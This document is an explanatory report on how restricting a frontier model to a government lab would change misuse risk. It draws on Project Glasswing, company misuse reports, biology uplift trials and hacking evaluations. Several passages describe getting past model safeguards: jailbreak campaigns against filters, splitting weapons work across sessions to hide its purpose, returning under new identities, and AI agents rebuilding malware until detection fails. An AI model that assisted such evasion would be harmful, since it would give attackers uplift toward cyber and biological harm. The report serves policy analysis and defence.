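# How restricted deployment by a government AI lab shifts the sources of misuse risk

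## Who could misuse a frontier model, and what changes if only a government can use it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Private companies build the leading American ones and mostly offer them to the public, an approach called broad deployment, through consumer apps and a paid programming interface (API) that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Customers receive the model's answers, but the company keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone may download their weights.

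Misuse means a person or organisation deliberately using a model to cause harm or exceed their authority. A gang that writes scam messages with a chatbot is misusing it, and so is a police force that runs a model over records it has no right to search. Accidents, and models that act against their operators, are separate problems. Companies try to stop misuse with safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. How much a misuse matters depends on uplift, which is how much the model increases someone's ability to do harm beyond what their existing tools allow.

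Restricted deployment limits a model to selected people or organisations. Some proposals would reserve the most capable models for the government's own work and put them in a government lab, a state-run or state-controlled project that builds frontier models and decides who may use them. Criminals and terrorists with ordinary accounts would lose access, but staff, agencies and political leaders would have it, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice what they did. The United States has no such lab, so the evidence on how one would behave is indirect. Much of it comes from models that companies released to a few organisations and from older government secrets, weapons and databases.

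Moving a frontier model from broad deployment to a government lab gives the state most of the company's control over it. Under broad deployment, users have only an account. The company holds the weights and the logs of what users ask, can ban users, and often keeps a less restricted version for its own staff. Government agencies are customers, and the company can refuse their terms. Political leaders can change the law, cancel contracts or impose export controls, but they have to go through the company to read a log or switch off a filter. Under a government lab, ordinary users lose their accounts, and the company becomes a contractor or is absorbed into the project. Agencies write their own terms of use, and political leaders appoint the people who keep the weights and the logs, so the state polices its own use.

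### The proposals

The best-known call for a government programme is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project priority for supplies. It did not specify who could use the resulting systems. One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The recommendation would be compatible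 with a subsidy to companies that go on selling to everyone, although its name suggests a secret weapons programme.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a stricter version, in which the US government centralises AGI development under its direct control. One possible way to do this is through the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to direct scarce supplies. Read literally, the Act would let the government take control of the computing power needed for frontier training, and so shut down rival projects without formally nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the feasibility of this is contested, and takes no position on whether centralisation would be a good idea.

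The journalist Spencer Ackerman also wants to nationalize AI companies, but for a different reason. In a column of 30 October 2026, republished with a new introduction in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and that the state should take the companies without paying their owners. Schneier and Sanders (2026) made a milder case for nationalization in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, citing the American record of fostering technology for the public good.

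These arguments concern ownership, which is separate from access. A state could own a lab and sell accounts to everybody. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) proposed something similar, a public, civilian-led national programme modelled on Apollo to spread AI through society. They objected to the Manhattan model partly because secret, centralised development would concentrate power.

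In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Most of Thierer's case concerns competition and innovation, but it also warns that governments could turn AI against their own citizens, since each new point of control is a new opportunity for abuse. The evidence comes from older information technologies and includes the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Those broadcasters are private companies, so the example also shows that officials can put pressure on firms they do not own. Private ownership is therefore a weaker protection than Thierer's argument requires, though a firm can at least resist in public and in court.

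### Project Glasswing

The nearest real case of restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which announced on 7 April 2026 that it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reason was that the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

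Anthropic gave the model to a short list of organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The list included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *Scoop* put the total at around 40 and reported, according to unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, was among the users Anthropic had not named. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 it already had. Anthropic held back from general release because, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of such a model for hacking. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, so the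 restriction would give defenders only a temporary head start.

A week later, Anthropic began restricting only the version of its model without certain safety filters. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted. For hacking, a probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic, and anything suspicious goes to a second model that decides whether to block it. On most interfaces, a weaker model then answers the flagged request. The split remained in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described that model and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model.

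Anthropic chose these users, and the US government tried to influence the choice. At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing capacity was not a constraint and that it was discussing new users with the government, in a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The larger June expansion followed. After the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to both, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government approved. By then the government had something close to a veto over Anthropic's choice of users.

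Glasswing is good evidence on how well access stays limited to a short list of users and on what a developer can see of them, but it is poor evidence on agencies and political leaders. Most of its members are companies and nonprofits looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems. An intelligence service has reasons to look for vulnerabilities in other people's systems, and Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model.

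### Five groups of possible misusers

Most governments worry mainly about outsiders who sign up for accounts like anyone else, such as fraudsters, hackers and would-be terrorists. Others gain access through theft or leaks. A foreign intelligence service might copy the weights, or a criminal might use a login stolen from a partner organisation.

Insider abuse is misuse by someone with legitimate access who breaks the organisation's rules for their own ends. Insiders exist under both arrangements, because developers use their models before selling them, and sometimes instead of selling them. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview described heavy use of the model inside the company while the public had no access. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself.

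Agency misuse is use by a government body beyond its legal authority or stated purpose. The officer using the model may be following instructions exactly, so a check on disobedient staff will not catch it. A harder case is use by the state itself, which political leaders order or approve and others call misuse, even where the law permits it. Axios reported that early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its Claude model available for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons.

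A single national project would also affect how far its users are ahead of everyone else. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its publisher labels rough, argues that one project with no competitors has little incentive to sell its best systems, which makes it more likely that a small group will have exclusive access to much stronger AI than everyone else has. The note adds that fewer independent experts would remain to expose malpractice.

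The table sets out what a government lab that serves only government bodies would change for each group.

| Group | Access | Safeguards | Exposure to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with accounts | From anyone who signs up to nobody | From filters and bans to a closed door | From company monitoring to none, if they move to another model |
| Outsiders who steal or exploit a leak | Theft becomes the only way in | None on copied weights, before or after | Possible during the theft; very little once the copy runs elsewhere |
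| Insiders | From company staff to lab staff, contractors and officials | Fewer blocks for more of the users | From company logs to government logs, often secret |
| Agencies | From customer to preferred user | From a company's terms to the agency's own rules and the law | Loses the company as a witness; courts, inspectors and legislators remain |
| State leaders | From pressure on a company to command of a lab | A company can no longer refuse; staff and courts still might | Depends on overseers with clearance, and on leaks |

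However, Anthropic concedes in its system card, in a passage about models that might misbehave in government service, that it has "limited visibility into government use". A government lab would remove even this partial outside oversight. Anthropic sees more of what its other customers do, because by default it keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of misuse as high if private development continues under light regulation and low under a US national project. It rates the risk of bad lock-in, such as a stable authoritarian regime, as middling in the first case and high in the second. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development over either arrangement. The drop in misuse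 risk also depends partly on how the paper classifies harms. Its misuse category mainly covers rogue actors, so a government that used its model to entrench itself would be counted under lock-in.

### Counting the harm

One formula puts all five groups on the same scale:

**Expected harm = the sum, over all groups, of N × t × s × h**

N is the number of people in the group who have access to the model during some period, such as a year. For agencies and state leaders, it makes sense to count the people who can order its use. The share of these people who try to misuse the model is t, and the share of those attempts that succeed despite safeguards is s. The average harm per success is h, which should include only uplift, not damage the same person would have done anyway with other tools.

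Restriction mainly reduces N. It cuts the number of outsiders with accounts from many millions to almost none, which no filter can match. But expected harm is the product of N, t, s and h, so a small group can matter as much as a vast one. A thousand officials produce the same expected harm as a hundred million account holders if t × s × h is a hundred thousand times larger for them. A difference that large is plausible, because the worst thing a state could do to its own population is far more harmful than a typical online fraud.

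Filters affect s. Anthropic tested its models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 built a full working attack on more than half of them. With the public version's safeguards on, the system flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 steps on average. The test did not include determined attempts to get around the filters, and Anthropic says doing so is extremely difficult but not impossible. Still, the results show how much s can differ between two people using the same weights. Insiders and agencies in a government lab would often use the model without filters, since finding and exploiting flaws is part of some agencies' job.

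Restricting a model to a government can change several parts of misuse risk at once. Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal but also more tempting, so each attempt would be less likely to succeed but there would be more attempts. It could not tell which effect would be larger. The harm from each successful attack can change too. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools to keep their systems safe. If a government keeps those tools to itself, fewer vulnerabilities get fixed, and attackers who get through can do more damage, whatever model they use.

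The formula is least reliable for state leaders. There are only a handful of them, the feared event may have no precedent, and an average over rare disasters is mostly a guess. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who considers a surveillance programme lawful and necessary will put its harm at zero, so the product will be zero whatever the other terms are.

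## How much misuse comes from public access, and how much would closing it prevent?

Most of what outsiders know about the misuse of frontier models comes from the companies that sell them, which investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and publish the cases they think others should learn from. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model on them. The people responsible included suspected state hackers, ordinary criminals, spyware vendors and political activists. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation campaign, involved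 the stronger class that includes Mythos and Fable.

The most elaborate hacking case involves a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. AI agents did most of the group's routine espionage work. They researched targets, registered misleading web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, other agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. The human operators stepped in mostly to improve the agents' instructions.

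Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and reached some individuals by tampering with hotel Wi-Fi. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority. The group was breaking into government networks long before chatbots could write code, so AI mainly gave it speed and scale. Defenders used to slow such groups down by detecting their tools and forcing them to build new ones. Anthropic thinks a group with this kind of automation can now, at least in theory, rebuild its tools faster than defenders can detect them.

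The biological cases are harder to judge, because the users were working scientists and Anthropic does not allege that they meant harm. In May 2026 the company found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also produce one. The researcher used rented American servers to disguise their location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's stronger models have classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests, including those for help constructing enhanced viruses. All of the exchanges therefore took place on two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger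 model could have given.

Other misuse required no special ability. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and nothing in any single conversation revealed the fraud.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560, or 67%, had used the model to develop malware in preparation for an attack. Only 54, or 6.5%, had asked for help moving from one machine to the next inside a victim's network. The researchers also scored each account by who the actor seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much damage was possible. The share with a medium score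 or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. The 67% is not a share of all Anthropic's bans or users, because the researchers chose accounts that they already knew to be malicious and on which they had enough detail to classify the methods.

OpenAI's cases look similar. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who used ChatGPT to advertise a fake dating agency, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and press victims for ever larger payments. Judging by their messages, they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify these figures. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes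 two groups of accounts, probably in China, that generated posts blaming data centres for high electricity bills and attacking American tariffs. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement.

### What the company reports leave out

These reports record only what the companies noticed, so they miss anyone who hid well enough or whose requests passed for ordinary work. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical ones. Neither company publishes how many people tried to misuse its models or how many succeeded, so nobody can calculate a misuse rate from these cases. The closest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's sweep of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, which found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

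Uplift depends on what the same people would have done without the model, which is also hard to tell. In the case with the best evidence, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff, ran thousands of fake accounts and used Chinese models on its own machines. Losing ChatGPT's help with the plan seems to have hindered it very little.

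The case of a weapons cell in northern Yemen is less clear. The cell used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets, and its members split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. They probably gained something, since they went back to Claude within hours of an apparently failed test launch to find out what went wrong. But Anthropic found that they had already built an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

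How many of these operations a government lab would have stopped depends on how much of the market it closed. If the government had reserved only the newest and strongest tier, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, nearly every published case would have gone ahead, because the people involved used models that companies could still have sold. If it had instead taken over all frontier models in late 2025, including the Opus models of the time, the Russian hackers would have lost Claude but could have turned to older commercial models or open-weight ones. Fraudsters would have lost least, since writing flirtatious messages doesn't require the strongest model. The dating-app studio already used a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human staff.

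Restriction would do much more against distillation, because a rival cannot harvest answers from a model it cannot query. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million distillation exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. All the campaigns it traced to Chinese labs since February targeted models on general sale, and it saw none against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Distillation matters for safety because the copied model lacks the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could also acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic competes with these labs and has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the same reasoning applies to any developer.

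Fable is nearly absent from the list of misused models, but this is weak evidence that its safeguards work, because Fable 5 had been on sale for a total of about two months when the period Anthropic covered ended. It went on sale on 9 June and was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July.

### How much help would a would-be bioterrorist get?

The strongest reason to end public access to a model is the risk of rare but much worse events, above all a deliberate epidemic. The company reports contain no such event, so the evidence has to come from experiments and expert judgement.

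*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment in a real laboratory, a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. About half the participants had only the internet, and the rest also had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone faced the same five tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants got safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know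 which group each one came from.

Few people finished all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The people with AI did somewhat better on the intermediate steps. More of them grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance), and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. On that estimate, AI helped a little or not at all, and it almost certainly did not triple the chance of success.

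The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. Its designers had expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also provided the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. It tested mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks.

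An earlier RAND Corporation experiment had a similar result. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), 45 participants planned a biological attack on paper, and teams with a chatbot did not score significantly higher than teams with only the internet.

On computer-based tasks, however, the gain was large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours in some cases. Novices with access to mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

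These results are compatible because a model can supply knowledge without supplying hands-on skill. Hong's participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models also often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a trained biologist could spot but a novice could not. None of these experiments measured what a skilled person with bad intentions would gain, and the people in Anthropic's biological cases were all skilled. So the trial is reassuring about amateurs using 2025 models but provides almost no evidence about a state weapons programme.

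Expert judgement addresses more of the question, but less rigorously. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change under various assumptions.

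| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with closed weights, safeguards against jailbreaking, and screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. In DNA screening, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and what they order. The survey assumed that major economies would require this screening by law.

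Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had matched them by April 2025. If the experts were right about the consequences, the risk had already risen fivefold. But o3 was one of the models in Hong's trial, in which novices with AI finished the core tasks no more often than novices without it. Either the experts put too much weight on a written test, or the danger comes from people more skilled than Hong's volunteers.

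Developers have become more worried since then. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the company concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and said that the model now outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. This is a developer's assessment of its model's capabilities, not a measurement of what a person achieved with it in a laboratory.

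### Hacking with the strongest models

In hacking, the harmful work happens on a computer, so a model can do much of it itself and the user doesn't need manual skill. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, checked Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of its own model, Mythos Preview, against the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some critics had considered its equal, was about three months ahead.

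That lead is in exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

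The British government's AI Security Institute agreed that the model was a step up. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported the largest improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence, which are closer to real intrusions than single puzzles are.

Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Two days before that review appeared, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, relying on its filters to withhold the dangerous abilities. The filters cover hacking, biology, chemistry and anything that looks like distillation, and Anthropic said the weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. The hacking filter covers reconnaissance and movement through a victim's network as well as exploits, because the company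 wanted to block every stage of an attack.

In early tests, one outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The company also paid outsiders to try to break the filters. The trade outlet SC Media put the public part of that effort at about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, but two people or teams found methods that worked on particular, simpler tasks.

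### The alternative is a guarded model

A government lab would replace a public model that already has safeguards, so closing access would prevent only the harm that those safeguards let through. Comparing the lab with a world in which anyone can use an unfiltered frontier model would overstate its benefit. Hong's volunteers had unfiltered access, which paying customers do not get. In the formula N × t × s × h, s should therefore be the success rate with safeguards on. If the filters worked as well against real attackers as they did in Anthropic's browser test, s would fall from more than half to less than one in a hundred, though determined attackers would probably do better than that.

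In the expert survey's influenza scenario, AI raises the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.25%, or by 0.95 percentage points. If the epidemic kills 100,000 people, that is 950 expected deaths a year. With safeguards and DNA screening in place, the increase is 0.1 points, or 100 expected deaths. A government lab that claimed to prevent 950 deaths would be counting about 850 that safeguards and screening would already have prevented.

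This calculation is rough, because the medians come from separate questions and nobody asked the experts about a model with no public users. The 0.4% also depends on both DNA screening and safeguards for the model. If governments never require screening, guarded access would leave more risk, and closing access would prevent more. But governments could require screening without building a lab, and it would also hinder people who don't use AI. The remaining tenth of a point would still amount to 10,000 expected deaths a year if the typical deliberate epidemic killed ten million people.

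For professional biology, the public version of the strongest model is already close to restricted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The August update cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through health and teaching questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. A government lab would prevent little additional misuse by people who stay within the filters, so its benefit would come almost entirely from stopping people who get around them.

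### When safeguards fail

Some people get around the safeguards. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dangerous uses despite the safeguards of the mid-2025 models. Companies have since tightened their filters, at least on their strongest models, but Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one for Fable 5 in a short initial test. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

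Attackers can share a method that works, and for everyone who has it, s jumps from nearly zero to nearly one until the developer blocks it. The two successes in 100,000 attempts therefore shouldn't be read as a success rate of one in 50,000. The useful quantity is the share of time during which attackers have a working method. As an illustration, if they needed six months to find one and the developer took two weeks to notice and block it, the filters would be open to those attackers for about 14 days in every 194, or 7% of the time. Halving the developer's response time would nearly halve that share.

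Two weeks of access to a model matters more for hacking than for biology. Someone with Mythos-level help developing exploits for that long could build a stock of attacks and use them until the victims fixed the flaws. Problems in laboratory work come up over months, so a novice who lost access to the model halfway through would probably lose most of its help.

Three days after Anthropic's Fable 5 went on sale, a US export-control directive led the company to suspend it and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around the filters on hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The directive barred access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check customers' nationality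 in real time, so it cut off everybody. The restrictions also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) noted. The government lifted them on 30 June. Around the same time, the German broadcaster DW reported, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Fable 5 suspension shows that officials can close a public model quickly when they think its safeguards have failed, without owning the lab that built it.

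Most of the failures in the company reports involved banned users coming back, not anyone breaking a filter. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where it does not sell its models. One of the scientists had sought help with a grant application for work at a military research institute that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's operator returned within days under new identities. It also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and tested its software to make sure those requests never reached Claude.

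Stolen credentials also get around bans, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. One activist used only stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. Closing public access would leave thieves with far fewer keys to steal. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. But this is only one case, and a foreign intelligence service would have more resources than a criminal group.

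Some requests went through even though the filters worked as intended. Researchers in two state-supported programmes used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. Anthropic had built its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they did not block this work. Another user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on immune evasion by the virus family that includes smallpox. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one, and a filter cannot determine the user's intent from such a request. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on who they are and where they work.

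This is the best evidence for restriction, and it comes from a company that profits from selling access. It supports vetting people who use a model for dangerous kinds of work, but it does not show that schoolteachers and accountants should lose access too, or that the government should do the vetting. Closing the part of the model that handles biology could remove the risk that filters leave there, but closing the rest would need a separate justification.

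Closing all public access would also remove one way companies learn about weapons work, since some of the people doing it use their models. One researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national programme used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the toxins' identities vague. Anthropic could see the request and the instruction to be vague, which a lab with no public users would not have seen.

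## Would a restricted model stay out of outsiders' hands?

Outsiders can get a restricted capability if it leaks from the people allowed to use it, or if someone else builds a comparable model and releases it publicly. Both happened with Claude Mythos Preview. A few hobbyists were using it on the day Anthropic announced it, and within five months an open-weight model came close to matching it at building attacks.

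### A contractor's login

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. One of them was an Anthropic contractor. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group relied partly on the contractor's access and partly on a guess about where Anthropic had put the model, based on an earlier data leak at another company.

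Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group did nothing worse than build simple websites, although one member claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The statement does not show that the company had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked, and the group still had access when the story ran.

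TNW called the incident a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance. A government lab would have vendors too, especially if it worked through contracts with AI companies.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so organisations. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 5,000 people and about 5% with 500. The one in 10,000 is invented, but any small figure gives the same pattern. A government lab with a short list of users would therefore be less likely to leak than Glasswing, but one that served every agency and its contractors might not be. The incident shows that access was poorly protected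 but not who else got in, so it doesn't support Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have broken in.

A stolen login is the least serious way for a restricted model to reach outsiders, because the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can record every request and close the account as soon as it learns of the theft.

### EternalBlue

A government lab could protect its model perfectly and still lose what the model had made. The best-known precedent is EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept for its own use. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. Nobody has publicly established how the group got it. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

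In May 2017, WannaCry, ransomware that the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England, and the Department of Health and Social Care put the cost at £92 million. NotPetya, which the same two governments attributed to the Russian military, followed in June, starting in Ukraine and spreading through multinational companies. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and put the damage in the billions of dollars. An American indictment in 2020 put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. In *Pirates without Borders*, the economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva found that the harm also spread to the victims' customers, which multiplied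 the initial fall in profits about fourfold.

The leak did not cause all of this damage, because NotPetya also spread using passwords it collected from infected machines and would have done harm without EternalBlue. But the case shows how a secret tool can be used less sparingly once it leaks. An intelligence service has reasons to use such a tool quietly on a few targets, because each use risks exposing it, while the people who picked up EternalBlue in 2017 had no such reason for restraint.

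A lab with a Mythos-class model could produce many more exploits than human experts can, and any that an agency stored for later use could also leak. Installing a fix protects a computer from a leaked exploit, but there is no equivalent remedy for a leaked model, because whoever has it can use it to look for other flaws.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are stored as files. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief needs expensive specialised chips to run a model of that size, but states have them and criminals can rent them.

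In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor misuse, improve the safeguards, control access or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's refusals, often easily. The same applies to stolen weights, except that the developer may not know about the theft.

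Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model. Closing public accounts does little in itself to prevent theft, because the weights have to be stored on servers either way. It might help somewhat, because a lab with few users needs copies in fewer data centres.

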